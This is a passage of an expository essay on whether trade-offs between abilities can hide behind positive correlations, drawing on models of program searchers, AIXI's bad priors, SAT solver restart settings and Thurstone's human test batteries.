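When all divisions are equally likely, every pair of tasks has the same correlation r. The general direction, which weights every task equally, then has the eigenvalue 1 + (n − 1)r. Every other independent direction contrasts some tasks with others and has the eigenvalue 1 − r. The first eigenvalue minus the second is n × r, so the general direction has the largest eigenvalue if and only if r is positive. In this symmetric model, a general factor therefore exists exactly when the effect of speed on the correlations outweighs that of competition.

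A general factor need not account for much of the variance. With ten regions and V = 0.25, its eigenvalue is about 1.73 out of 10, or 17% of the variance. With V = 1, it is about 4.17, or 42%. Psychologists calculate the same percentage for human test batteries.

If r is negative, it can't be very negative for long lists of tasks. This holds for any set of scores, symmetric or not. Rescale each score to have variance 1 and add them up. The variance of the total is

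n + n(n − 1) × (average correlation),

and a variance can't be below zero. The average correlation therefore can't be below −1/(n − 1). For two tasks this limit is −1, for ten it is −0.11, and for a hundred it is −0.01. A population whose members all have the same total score, as in the No Free Lunch results, sits exactly at the limit.

Abilities can trade off severely even when the average correlation between tests is near zero. Suppose ten tests fall into two groups of five, with correlations of +1 within each group and −1 between the groups. Of the 45 pairs, 25 are perfectly negative, yet the average is only −0.11. The average correlation in a large battery cannot be strongly negative for arithmetic reasons, so the absence of a strongly negative average is not evidence about the people who take the tests.

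### How differences in speed hide trade-offs

Biologists met this problem earlier. An animal that puts more of its food into eggs has less for its own upkeep, but an animal that finds more food can have more of both. In *Acquisition and Allocation of Resources* (1986), Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong modeled two traits that draw on a single pool of resources. Individuals differ in the size of the pool, which corresponds to speed in the searcher model, and in how they divide it, which corresponds to the shares. Large differences in pool size can make the correlation between the traits positive even though every individual faces a trade-off.

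The four types of searcher show the same thing. At k = 4, the correlation between algebra and crosswords is +0.23 in the whole population but −1 among searchers of equal speed. A study that recruits only people of similar speed could therefore find trade-offs that a study of the wider population would not, and both studies would be correct.

This comparison requires a separate measurement of speed. If we instead estimate each person's general level by their average score and subtract it from each of their scores, the remainders add up to zero for every person. If the remainders have equal variances across the n tests, their average correlation is exactly −1/(n − 1), whether or not there is any trade-off. With two tests, the correlation is always −1, even if the two skills are unrelated.

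### A programming language is a search emphasis

Levin search divides its time by a fixed rule, but two Levin searchers can still differ in emphasis because each program's share depends on its code length, and so on the programming language. If all the programs in some region are ten bits longer in one searcher's language than in another's, the first searcher is 2^10 = 1,024 times slower there, although it still satisfies Levin's guarantee.

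Suppose half the population uses a language in which the best algebra program takes 20 bits and the best crossword program takes 30, and the other half uses a language in which the lengths are reversed. The share ratio is then 1,024. If half of each group is twice as fast as the rest, the formula for two tasks gives a correlation of −0.98. The correlation would be positive only if speeds differed more than 1,024-fold. Ten bits is barely more than one character of ordinary text, which is a small difference between languages. Some real logic solvers have settings that change how they divide their effort in a similar way.

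A change of language can speed up the search in one region by much more than it slows the search in another. For example, any language can be changed so that a favoured 20-bit program gets the one-bit code 0 and every other code gets a 1 in front. The favoured program becomes about 524,000 times faster to find, while the search for any other program takes only twice as long. This is an extreme form of the thinning that occurs with many regions.

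Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, treats the choice of language as an advantage because it lets a designer build in whatever is already known about the problems. He compares this to what a human infant is born with. An infant's body is ready for air and certain infections, and its brain is ready to learn to walk and to speak whatever language it hears. If people are born with different preparation, they differ in search emphasis before they have learned anything.

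### When a bad language does permanent damage

A bad choice of language slows Levin search by at most a constant factor, and it adds only a limited number of mistakes to prediction, however long the sequence. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI, the agent at the centre of Hutter's framework for environments that react, has no such protection. AIXI gives every computable environment a weight that depends on its code length. These weights form its prior, its beliefs before it has any experience. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

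One example is the "dogmatic prior". For any routine that a computer could follow, there is a language that makes AIXI about 99.9% certain that the first departure from the routine will bring a reward of zero from then on. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so AIXI values a departure at no more than about 0.001. It keeps to the routine as long as it expects the routine to earn more than that. Because it never departs, it never sees evidence against its belief, so it is as certain after a million steps as at the start.

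The routine can be poor. Leike and Hutter consider a task in which the agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. If the routine gets every third bit right and the rest wrong, AIXI will follow it forever, although guessing at random would get half of them right. Even for a certainty of about 99.9%, programs from an ordinary language need at most ten extra bits in the dogmatic one. Ten extra bits would slow Levin search by a factor of 1,024, whereas AIXI's loss under the dogmatic language can be permanent.

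A second example is the "indifference prior". If the agent has a fixed lifetime, there is a language in which every course of action looks equally good, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable routine, some language makes AIXI score almost exactly what the routine would score in every environment. So for any population of computable agents, there is a population of AIXIs, identical except for their languages, with nearly the same scores and therefore nearly the same correlations. This holds even if abilities in algebra and crosswords have a correlation of −1 in the original population. In this setting, a shared general design doesn't restrict the pattern of abilities beyond the limits that apply to all computable agents.

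The languages in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but it is hard to define what makes a language natural. One proposal is to allow only languages with short translations to and from a reference language, but someone then has to choose the reference. An earlier attempt to define an average over all universal machines failed because the average doesn't exist.

More exploration helps an agent with a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists bad priors among the obstacles for AIXI, and suggests Thompson sampling as a remedy. The agent picks an environment with a probability that matches its belief, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. A dogmatic agent would occasionally pick an environment without the threat and discover that nothing terrible happens. Leike and Hutter warn that an agent guaranteed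 to try everything will also try things it has good reason to think disastrous.

Smith's learner doesn't face this danger. His tests don't react, so trying a bad program uses computing time but can't ruin the future. AIXI also succeeds at predicting sequences if it maximizes only its next reward, because a threat about the distant future then has no effect. For learners like Smith's, a bad language only delays success, though the delay can be long.

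### How experience changes the shares

The shares in the model are fixed, but a learner that reuses parts of old solutions changes them. Solomonoff's machine does this by giving a higher probability to parts that recur. If a solution has probability p and takes time t to generate and test, the search takes about t/p, so doubling p halves the search time.

Achille and Soatto express the gain in bits. The base-2 logarithm of the speed-up equals the information that past experience shares with the new solution, which is the number of bits by which the experience shortens the solution's description. The same holds for the relevant part of a hint.

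Experience can act either as search power or as search emphasis. Suppose half the population has studied geometry. This saves them ten bits on trigonometry and ten on mechanics, but adds one bit on crosswords, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If half of each group is also twice as fast as the rest, trigonometry and mechanics have a correlation of 1, while trigonometry and crosswords have a correlation of −0.63. Speeds would have to differ about ninefold to remove the negative correlation. If the better educated half had instead studied a bit of everything and saved a few bits on all three tasks, all the correlations would be positive, even though the searchers would be running the same algorithm as before.

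Practice speeds up the search only if the tasks are related. Achille and Soatto show that the saving can't exceed the length of the shortest program that describes how the tasks arise. If a 20-bit program generates all the tasks, practice can speed up the search by at most a factor of about a million. They argue that human language has no such fixed limit, since the information shared between one stretch of text and the next grows with length. If the same is true of human tasks, experience helps most on the problems with the longest solutions, and differences in education should show most clearly there.

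Differences in emphasis are also easier to remove than differences in speed, at least for machines. Solomonoff notes that simple versions of his system can merge the probabilities of machines that had different training. Suppose two searchers run at the same speed, but each solves tasks in its own speciality 1,024 times faster than the other does. A third searcher of the same speed could use the average of their shares. Its share in any region would be at least half the larger of the two, so it would take at most twice as long as the better specialist on any task. If all the searchers in a population adopted the same average, only speed would vary, and the correlations would return to 1.

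## Logic-problem solvers whose settings favour one kind of problem

Unlike the invented searchers in the last section, SAT solvers are real search programs with adjustable settings. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and determines whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes the whole formula true. The formula is satisfiable if such a choice exists and unsatisfiable otherwise. Engineers use these solvers to check hardware and software designs, and the largest formulas have millions of variables.

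Three-colouring, for example, translates easily into such a formula. Each variable stands for a statement such as "point A is red". The formula is a list of clauses, and at least one alternative in each clause must be true. One clause is "A is red, or A is green, or A is blue". If A and C are linked, another is "A is not red, or C is not red".

### How a conflict-driven solver searches

*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) as the dominant method in modern solvers. Suppose a solver must colour each point red, green or blue so that linked points differ. Points C and D are linked to each other and to both A and B. The solver guesses that A is red, then guesses a colour for some distant point, then guesses that B is green. Next it works out what follows from these guesses, a step called propagation.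 C and D must both be blue, because each is linked to a red point and a green one. But C and D are also linked to each other, so this is a conflict.

The solver traces the conflict back to its causes and can add a new clause, "A is not red, or B is not green". It then undoes every guess made after the one about A, including the guess about the distant point, which had nothing to do with the conflict. Since A is still red, the solver can immediately infer from the new clause that B is not green. The clause also prevents it from trying the same combination anywhere else in the search.

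The solver restarts from time to time. It drops all its current guesses but keeps learned clauses and a score for each variable, based on how often that variable has been involved in recent conflicts. When it guesses again, it starts with high-scoring variables.

If every variable has a value and there is no conflict, the formula is satisfiable. If a conflict remains when there are no guesses left to undo, it is unsatisfiable. One series of correct guesses is enough to show that a formula is satisfiable, but showing that it is unsatisfiable requires a proof that covers every possible assignment. The solver builds that proof out of learned clauses. Samar, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers*, prove that on one family of unsatisfiable formulas, a suitably configured CDCL solver needs only polynomial time, while the older method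 without learning needs exponential time.

### Settings that help on one kind of formula

Oh (2016), in *Improving SAT Solvers by Exploiting Empirical Characteristics of CDCL*, tested how settings affect solvers' performance on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. He used 469 satisfiable and 417 unsatisfiable industrial problems from the 2013 to 2015 competitions, and gave each solver 1,800 seconds per formula.

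One experiment compared two restart policies. The older policy, named after the computer scientist Michael Luby, restarts fairly rarely and sometimes leaves the search alone for a long stretch. The newer one comes from a solver called Glucose and restarts much more often, whenever the clauses it has learned recently look worse than average. Oh ran both policies in Glucose and in 999ED, his own modification of the older solver MiniSat. He also ran the original MiniSat, which uses the slow policy. These are the totals for the three years:

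| Solver and restart policy | Satisfiable formulas solved | Unsatisfiable formulas solved |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose, rapid | 306 | 276 |
| Glucose, slow | 337 | 238 |
| 999ED, rapid | 318 | 277 |
| 999ED, slow | 336 | 213 |
| MiniSat, slow | 298 | 180 |

In both Glucose and 999ED, slow restarts helped on satisfiable formulas and hurt on unsatisfiable ones in each of the three years. Oh conjectures that long stretches without a restart give the solver time to reach a complete assignment, while frequent restarts help it learn the short clauses it needs to prove a formula unsatisfiable.

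How much slow restarts help on satisfiable formulas depends heavily on which formulas are in the test. In a separate run on the 2013 problems with a longer time limit, 999ED solved 119 satisfiable formulas with slow restarts and 100 with rapid ones. A single family of 30 related formulas accounted for 12 of those 19 extra solutions. The pattern is also not universal. *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020) proves that, for some simplified solvers, restarts bring an exponential speed-up on a family of satisfiable formulas.

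Learned clauses also matter more for unsatisfiable formulas than for satisfiable ones. Oh changed Glucose so that it permanently kept only clauses below a strict quality limit, and held at most 20,000 others temporarily. At the strictest limit, it kept no clauses permanently. It still solved 219 satisfiable formulas, 72% as many as ordinary Glucose, but only 86 unsatisfiable ones, 31% as many. *Revisiting Restarts of CDCL* (2024) reports a similar asymmetry on the 2020 competition problems, where keeping more learned clauses after certain restarts helped on unsatisfiable formulas.

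A user who doesn't know in advance whether a formula is satisfiable can't choose the right setting, so Oh had his solver alternate between phases without restarts and phases with rapid restarts. On 600 problems from 2011 and 2013, this raised the number of satisfiable formulas solved from 197 to 219, while the number of unsatisfiable ones stayed at 227. Most of the gain came from the same family of 30 formulas. When he also added a middle class of clauses, which the solver keeps as long as it continues to use them, it solved 227 satisfiable formulas and 234 unsatisfiable ones.

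Winning solvers have used separate phases since 2016, an idea that Biere, Fleury and colleagues credit to Oh in *The SAT Museum* (2023). Kissat, a leading current solver, has options that favour one kind of problem or the other. Its manual page in Debian, a free operating system, lists presets called "sat" and "unsat". The "sat" preset sets the restart interval to 50 conflicts and makes more use of the largest conflict-free assignment found so far when guessing values. The "unsat" preset turns off the phases with few restarts. Debian's manual page for CaDiCaL, a related solver, lists presets with the same names.

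### Correlations across the settings of one solver

We can treat each combination of solver and restart policy as an individual, and the two kinds of formula as two tests. Oh doesn't calculate correlations, but we can calculate them from his counts. Among the four versions of Glucose and 999ED in the table, the correlation between the numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas solved is −0.88. We would expect this from Smith's Warning, because the general method is the same in all four and the setting that varies helps on one task and hurts on the other.

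Adding the original MiniSat, which solves the fewest formulas of both kinds, changes the correlation to +0.09. The solvers then differ in overall quality as well as in which kind they favour, and this hides the strong trade-off among the other four.

Other settings produce positive correlations. Oh tried eleven limits on which learned clauses to keep permanently, and across these the correlation is +0.92. It falls to +0.46 without the two strictest limits, which are bad for both kinds of formula, though far worse for unsatisfiable ones. He also made Glucose pick some of its variables at random. With 10% random choices, it solved 269 satisfiable formulas, down from 337, and 223 unsatisfiable ones, down from 238. Across the ten levels of randomness he tried, the correlation is +0.83.

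So not every adjustable setting acts as a search emphasis. Random choices damage both kinds of search, although by different amounts, and a population that varies only in randomness looks much like one that varies in speed. Restart frequency does act as a search emphasis, because the best value for one kind of formula is poor for the other.

These correlations also depend on which values Oh tested. If he had tried ten bad clause limits instead of two, the correlation would have been closer to 1. Natural populations have their own spread of settings, and we can't learn that spread from an experiment like this.

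### Correlations across different solvers

Competition entrants are a more natural population, since nobody chose them to illustrate a point. Some past entrants were marked specialists. In the industrial tracks of four competitions from 2009 to 2014, Glucose always came first or second on unsatisfiable formulas, but between 8th and 14th on satisfiable ones. In the 2014 competition, the winner on satisfiable formulas was a modified MiniSat with slow restarts that came 13th on unsatisfiable ones. Most modified MiniSats kept the old restart policy because the rules allowed them only small changes, and Oh thinks this policy is why they did so well on satisfiable formulas.

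*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) gives separate results for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. The three best solvers overall solved 173, 163 and 157 satisfiable formulas, and 154, 158 and 160 unsatisfiable ones, respectively. The correlation is almost exactly −1, but the sample is misleading because these solvers were selected for their high totals. A solver that was weaker on satisfiable formulas had to be stronger on unsatisfiable ones to reach the top three.

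The full results list 22 solvers for each kind of formula, in an order that matches the published counts of formulas solved. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.03. CaDiCaL came first on unsatisfiable formulas and 15th on satisfiable ones, while the overall winner, a version of Kissat, came first on satisfiable formulas and 14th on unsatisfiable ones. These results show no sign of a general factor or of a strong overall trade-off.

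This estimate is rough, because with 22 solvers chance alone could easily produce anything between about −0.4 and +0.4. The order on unsatisfiable formulas also rests on tiny differences, as only seven formulas separate first place from 14th. Differences in overall quality are small too, because the entrants are closely related. Kissat and CaDiCaL come from the same team, and Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain in *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025* that they spent their effort on moving features from Kissat to CaDiCaL. Many of the other entrants are modified versions of one or the other.

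They are much larger across generations. For the museum project, Biere and colleagues collected 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, most of them competition winners, and ran them on the same hardware with problems from six competitions between 2002 and 2022. Newer solvers generally did better on every set, including the oldest. The solvers' rankings on the 2002 and 2021 problems correlate at about +0.95.

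The two figures measure slightly different things, because the museum groups problems by year and not by whether the formula is satisfiable. Finding out whether results on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas also correlate across generations would require separate counts for the 24 solvers. Oh's table makes such a correlation likely, since Glucose with slow restarts beats MiniSat with slow restarts on both kinds. According to the museum paper, its authors take part in the competitions themselves, and developers tune new solvers on old competition problems. This tuning could inflate the correlation between old sets, but it can't explain why the 2022 winner did well on the 2022 problems, which its developers had not seen.

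The rule for speed ratios and share ratios predicts this contrast. Solvers drawn from thirty years of progress differ more in overall quality than in emphasis, while a single year's entrants differ mainly in emphasis and luck.

### Why no search is good at everything

The trade-off between restart policies might look like an example of No Free Lunch. Hibbard's No Free Lunch result was about agents, but David Wolpert and William Macready had published one for optimization in 1997. In *Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search*, Sam, Williams and colleagues prove a version for searches for a target in a finite set of possible answers. Any two methods have the same total success over a collection of targets if the collection is closed under permutation, meaning that any relabelling of the possible answers turns every target in the collection into one that is also in it.

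Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, and a searcher may open two. One searcher always opens the two on the left, and another opens the two on the right. Each finds the prize in two of the four cases. No other order would do better, because an empty box gives no clue about which of the others holds the prize.

In a related result, George Montañez and colleagues proved in 2019 that a search can't be favourably biased towards many distinct targets at once. Bias here is the amount by which a method's chance of hitting a target exceeds that of picking answers at random. The simplest case is a single guess among 1,000 answers. A random guess has a 0.1% chance of hitting any given answer. Another method can do better on some answers, but its chances across all 1,000 must add up to 100%, so it can have a chance of 10% or more on at most ten of them.

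Sam and colleagues illustrate bias with a driver looking for a parking space. Spaces far from the entrance are usually free, so a driver who checks those first tends to find one sooner than a driver who checks at random. This habit would not help if free spaces were equally likely to be anywhere.

The same goes for correlations. Suppose people only pose problems whose answers are among ten of the 1,000. One searcher spreads its probability evenly over all 1,000 answers, so it has a 0.1% chance of solving each problem. A second puts half its probability on the ten and has a 5% chance on each, and a third puts all of it there and has a 10% chance on each. Across these three searchers, the chances of success on any two of the ten problems have a correlation of 1. Each searcher's chances still add up to 100% over the 1,000 answers, and the second and third do worse than the first only on problems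 that nobody poses.

CDCL solvers seem to show this kind of trade-off. They handle huge industrial formulas, many of which have proofs built mostly from simple clauses, but do very badly on randomly generated ones. They also fail on the pigeonhole problem, which asks whether each of several pigeons can have its own hole when there are too few holes. The formulas are tiny, and a person can easily see that they are unsatisfiable, but the kind of proof that CDCL builds has to be exponentially long. The 2013 competition included 14 formulas with this difficulty. Only two solvers solved any of them, both using extra techniques outside CDCL, and one solved all 14 in a fraction of a second because it had a special method for counting.

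The theorems compare only methods that make the same number of guesses, so they don't cover differences in speed. A searcher that has time to open three of four boxes instead of two, in random order, finds the prize with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2, wherever it is. In a population of searchers that differ in speed, success rates on different problems can therefore correlate positively, even over all possible problems.

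For the same reason, the theorems don't explain why slow restarts help on satisfiable formulas and hurt on unsatisfiable ones. Industrial formulas are a small, highly structured selection, so a new method can improve on both kinds, as Oh's final version did. The limit on bias starts to matter once the searchers have little probability left to move from problems that nobody poses. If every searcher in the example already puts all its probability on the ten answers, one that improves on some of them has to get worse on others. If the ten also have equal variances, their average correlation is −1/9.

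## Human mental test batteries: the general factor and the negative pairs

A SAT solver's manual lists its settings, so we can change one and see how that affects the solver's performance on each kind of formula. Nobody has such a list for the human mind, so we have to infer its settings from the correlations between people's test scores.

Smith reprints two tables of these correlations, each for 11 tests. One comes from 101 students at the University of California, and the other from a representative sample of 365 Scots who took the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard intelligence test. The Scots defined words, repeated strings of digits, did mental arithmetic, copied patterns with coloured blocks and put together jigsaw-like puzzles, among other things. The students took mostly similar tests, but also Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker chooses the picture that best completes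 a pattern.

| | Students | Scots |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest correlation | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| Largest correlation | 0.566 | 0.72 |
| Average correlation | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 4.27 | 5.28 |
| Second eigenvalue | 1.77 | 1.08 |
| Share of variance in the leading direction | 39% | 48% |

All 55 correlations are positive in both tables. With only 101 students, chance typically moves a correlation near zero by about 0.1 in either direction. Three of the students' correlations are smaller than that, so their true values could be zero or slightly negative. The Scottish table is more convincing because chance errors there are about half as large and the smallest correlation is 0.14. Smith also cites all-positive tables from about 1,100 Dutch people who took the Wechsler tests and from 981 Swedish sixth-graders who took 22 tests.

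### How dominant is the general factor?

We can picture the scores as a cloud of points, with one point for each person and one dimension for each test. For two positively correlated tests, the cloud is roughly an ellipse whose long axis is the overall direction. The length of each axis is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores along it, which is the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue.

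Smith interprets the standard theory of the general factor to mean that this cloud is "needlelike". For the students, the longest axis is √(4.27/1.77) = 1.55 times as long as the second, and for the Scots it is √(5.28/1.08) = 2.21 times as long. In eight other datasets he collected, the ratio ranges from 1.42, for 5,158 people who took aircrew selection tests, to 2.29. He concludes that the cloud is shaped more like a brick than a needle.

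Part of this disagreement is about units. Psychologists usually compare variances, and by that measure the Scots' leading direction is 4.9 times as large as the second. Both measures are valid, but the axis ratio better reflects how far apart people's scores are. The general factor is also clearly more than noise. If the 11 tests were uncorrelated, chance would produce a largest eigenvalue of about 1.4 in a sample of 365 people and about 1.8 in a sample of 101.

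The general factor accounts for less of the variance among the students than among the Scots. We would expect this if a university admits people within a fairly narrow range of general ability. In the model of program searchers, narrowing the range of speeds has the same effect, because it doesn't change the differences in emphasis. But the two batteries aren't identical, and the student sample is small.

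Smith also compared the second directions in the two tables and found little agreement. But he seems to have swapped their labels, since multiplying the tables by the directions shows that the one he gives for the students belongs to the Scots, and vice versa. With the labels corrected, both directions contrast verbal tests with spatial ones. Among the Scots, jigsaw-like puzzles and block patterns are at one end, and repeating digits and vocabulary are at the other. Among the students, Raven's matrices and a spatial test are at one end, and vocabulary and finding similarities are at the other. The match is imperfect, since spotting what is missing from a picture falls on the verbal side for the students and on the spatial side for the Scots.

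He is right that these directions are hard to measure. When he added random errors of a realistic size to the Scottish correlations, the weights of the second direction changed by about their own size, because the second and third eigenvalues, 1.08 and 0.91, are close. If they were equal, any mixture of the two directions would describe the data equally well.

### What positive correlations guarantee

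The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that a table of positive correlations has a general factor. The variance of a weighted sum of scores is found by multiplying the two weights for each pair of tests by the correlation between them, then adding up the results. If the correlations are all positive, two weights with opposite signs make a negative contribution. Making all the weights positive turns these contributions positive and leaves the others unchanged, so the variance rises. The direction with the most variance therefore can't have weights of both signs.

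The theorem doesn't say that this direction has much more variance than the next one. For that, Smith uses a stronger version, which limits the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first:

second eigenvalue / first eigenvalue ≤ (1 − m)/(1 + m),

where m is the smallest entry in the table divided by the largest. In a correlation table, the largest entry is the 1 on the diagonal, so m is just the smallest correlation. With two tests, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, and the ratio is exactly equal to the limit.

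With 11 tests, the limit is much less informative. The Scots' smallest correlation is 0.14, so the second eigenvalue could be as much as 0.86/1.14 = 75% of the first, though it is actually 20%. For the students, the limit is 93% and the actual figure is 41%. The limit guarantees that the second eigenvalue is at most a quarter of the first only if every correlation is at least 0.6. Smith correctly argues that high enough correlations would force one factor to dominate, but the correlations in these tables are too low to do that.

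The average correlation gives a better estimate of the first eigenvalue. If we weight all N tests equally, the variance in that direction is 1 + (N − 1) × (average correlation). The first eigenvalue is the largest variance in any direction, so it can't be smaller than this. For the Scots, the minimum is 1 + 10 × 0.417 = 5.17, close to the actual eigenvalue of 5.28. For the students, the minimum is 4.22 and the actual eigenvalue is 4.27.

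But a large first eigenvalue doesn't imply a small second one. Suppose there are five verbal tests and five spatial tests, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and 0.05 between the groups. All the correlations are positive. Their average is 0.38 and the leading direction accounts for 44.5% of the variance, both between the values for the students and the Scots. Yet the first two eigenvalues are 4.45 and 3.95, so differences in overall ability account for only slightly more variance than differences in whether people are better at verbal or spatial tests. The ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first is 0.89, just under Smith's limit of 0.90. The limit is weak for real batteries because it must also hold for populations like this one.

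So the clear gap between the first and second eigenvalues in the Scottish table doesn't follow from the correlations being positive. Smith's prediction of a dominant factor requires both the gap and the positive correlations.

### How a positive table can hide a trade-off

Suppose the correlations in another battery are 0.7 within the verbal and spatial groups and 0.3 between them. Two quite different populations could produce these correlations.

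In the first, people differ in overall search power and in search emphasis. Each score has a variance of 1, of which power contributes 0.5, emphasis 0.2 and luck 0.3. Greater emphasis on verbal programs raises verbal scores and lowers spatial ones. Two verbal scores or two spatial scores therefore have a correlation of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, while a verbal and a spatial score have a correlation of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

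In the second population, no ability trades off against another. A general ability contributes 0.3 to the variance of every score. A verbal skill contributes 0.4 to the variance of verbal scores, and an unrelated spatial skill contributes 0.4 to the variance of spatial scores. The correlations are again 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 within each group of tests and 0.3 between the groups.

No analysis of the correlations alone can tell these populations apart. But if the correlation between the groups were negative, the second explanation would fail, because a general ability can't contribute a negative amount of variance. A few negative pairs therefore matter more to Smith's Warning than hundreds of positive ones.

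Psychologists have had a similar argument over how to describe such tables. L. L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, thought the mind had several primary abilities. *The Factorial Isolation of Primary Abilities* (Thurstone, 1936) describes fifteen hours of tests taken by 240 student volunteers. He interpreted the results as uncorrelated factors, such as number, visualizing and memory, with no general factor. Holzinger and Harman (1938), in *Comparison of Two Factorial Analyses*, used the same correlations but assumed from the start that there was a general factor. They found one, and the smaller factors they found for groups of tests closely resembled Thurstone's.

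Thurstone later allowed his primary abilities to correlate. In *Factorial Studies of Intelligence* (1941), Thurstone and Thurstone then found a general factor behind these abilities in eighth-graders. *Factorial analysis of Thurstone's seven primary abilities* (1943) reports the same for 170 engineering freshmen. A general factor and distinct primary abilities can therefore both describe the same people.

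Tests on the same subject matter can depend on different primary abilities. In the eighth-grade study, choosing a synonym from a printed list depended on verbal comprehension, while writing down synonyms for easy words depended on word fluency, the ability to think of words quickly. Each test depended hardly at all on the other ability. The Thurstones add that what a test measures depends on who takes it. A vocabulary test might measure comprehension in children but only speed in graduates who know all the words.

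### Vocabulary and pictures of hands

Smith looked for negative correlations in Thurstone's student data, published in full in 1938, because it was collected before decades of test development had weeded out tests that didn't fit. The 57 tests form 1,596 pairs. Smith counted 1,529 correlations above 0.05, 52 between −0.05 and 0.05, and 15 below −0.05. The three lowest were:

| Correlation | First test | Second test |
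|---|---|---|
| −0.22 | Knowing the meanings of 100 words | Telling whether pictures show left or right hands |
| −0.16 | Listing synonyms for a word | Telling whether one picture of a flag is a mirror image of another |
| −0.12 | Describing someone in writing, scored by the number of words | Recognising abstract figures seen earlier |

In each pair, one test involves words and the other involves pictures. Five of the next six pairs also include at least one of these six tests. Smith calculates that the probability of this pattern arising by chance is below 0.00008, and concludes that at least one kind of ability trades off with another.

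The correlations are less precise than they look. Thurstone used tetrachoric coefficients, which he calculated by dividing the students into an upper and a lower half on each test. If two tests were uncorrelated, we would expect 60 of the 240 students to be in the upper half on both. For a coefficient of −0.22, the most negative in the table, the number is about 52, only eight fewer.

Holzinger and Harman give the probable error of a tetrachoric coefficient in this sample as 0.072, meaning that half of all chance values would be within 0.072 of zero. This corresponds to a standard error of about 0.107, so −0.22 is about two standard errors below zero. That would be weak evidence of a negative correlation if the pair had been chosen in advance, but it is no evidence here because −0.22 is the lowest of 1,596 coefficients.

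Suppose that 47 of the pairs have a true correlation of exactly zero and that the rest have true correlations too high to come out negative by chance. I chose 47 because we would then expect 15 of them to fall below −0.05, matching Smith's count. We would also expect about 8 at −0.10 or lower and 1 at −0.22 or lower, and the actual numbers are 9 and 1. The whole negative end of the table is therefore what we would expect if about 3% of the pairs had a true correlation of zero.

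Smith's probability is so low because he was testing something else, whether the same few tests would keep appearing in the most negative pairs. His calculation treats the pairs as independent, but a test that has little in common with the others will have many low correlations. Holzinger and Harman estimated how strongly each test was related to the general factor. The figures range from 0.25 to 0.87, and the two lowest are for listing synonyms and the number of words written. Hands, flags and abstract figures are also low, at 0.32, 0.36 and 0.37. If only the general factor connected two tests, their correlation would be the product of their figures. For listing synonyms and flags that is 0.09, which is small enough that chance could easily make the observed correlation negative.

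The calculation also includes a probability of 0.04 for the three pairs being so alike, which Smith estimated after he had noticed the likeness. Even if the likeness is real, it shows only that verbal and spatial tests have unusually low correlations, not that the true correlations are negative, because pairs with true correlations of zero would also fall at the bottom of the table.

Holzinger and Harman's model gives every test a positive weight on the general factor. The differences between its correlations and those in Thurstone's 1938 data have a standard deviation of 0.098, slightly less than we would expect from chance. So the data can be explained without any trade-offs between abilities.

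### Crossing out X's and reading

Smith found a better example in the Thurstones' study of eighth-graders, which has complete results for 710 children on 60 tests, giving 1,770 pairs of tests. The three lowest correlations, −0.161, −0.152 and −0.138, all involve Scattered X's, a test in which the children circled every X among scattered letters. The tests paired with it were one of sentence completion and two of reading comprehension.

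These are ordinary correlations, and the sample is three times as large, so the standard error is about 0.038 and the lowest correlation is 4.3 standard errors below zero. If two tests were uncorrelated, the probability of a result at least this far from zero in either direction would be about 0.000017. Multiplying by the 1,770 pairs that Smith searched gives about 0.03. This correction is probably too strict, because most of the pairs have clearly positive correlations and had little chance of coming out so low. In this group of children, those who were better at finding X's were probably slightly worse at reading.

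Smith's figure of 0.00001 is again too low. He puts the probability that the three lowest pairs would all share a test at 1 in 3,600, but for three pairs drawn at random it is about 1 in 470. The three results also aren't independent evidence. Children who do well on one reading test tend to do well on the others, so anything that makes Scattered X's correlate negatively with one of them will probably make it correlate negatively with the rest.

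The relationship is weak in any case. A correlation of −0.161 means that differences in one score account for 2.6% of the variance in the other. The study also gives little support to the first example. Smith suspects that the Thurstones had removed the tests that caused the 1938 negative correlations. They did leave out the pictures of hands, but they kept the flags and the abstract figures, and they included a test of writing synonyms. None of these tests appears in the three pairs with the lowest correlations.

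### Noise, separate mechanisms or search emphasis

Noise is enough to explain the 1938 results, but probably not the result for Scattered X's. Smith's explanation is that one ability in such a pair is inborn. That is conceivable for telling left hands from right hands, but much less so for finding X's, because people have to learn the alphabet.

His explanation also fails to predict a negative correlation. If a separate mechanism unrelated to the general algorithm handles one task, the correlation should be zero, or positive if good health or good sleep helps both mechanisms. For the correlation to be negative, the two mechanisms would have to compete for something, such as brain tissue or practice time, which brings back the trade-off the explanation was meant to avoid.

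Search emphasis does predict negative correlations. Children whose minds favour quick visual scanning might be slower to find the programs needed for reading. But then other tests of scanning should also correlate negatively with reading. The Thurstones' battery included tests of finding identical numbers and identical pictures, both better measures of what they called perceptual speed than the test of finding X's. Neither test's correlation with reading is among the three lowest. An emphasis that affects finding X's but not finding matching numbers would be very narrow.

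A more ordinary explanation is age. All the children were in the same grade, so the older ones would have included some who had been held back. Those children may have read worse than their classmates but, being older, worked faster on a simple visual task. Age caused a negative correlation of this kind in one of Spearman's experiments. The Thurstones found that older children tended to do worse on reasoning. They recorded each child's age, so comparing children of the same age could test this explanation.

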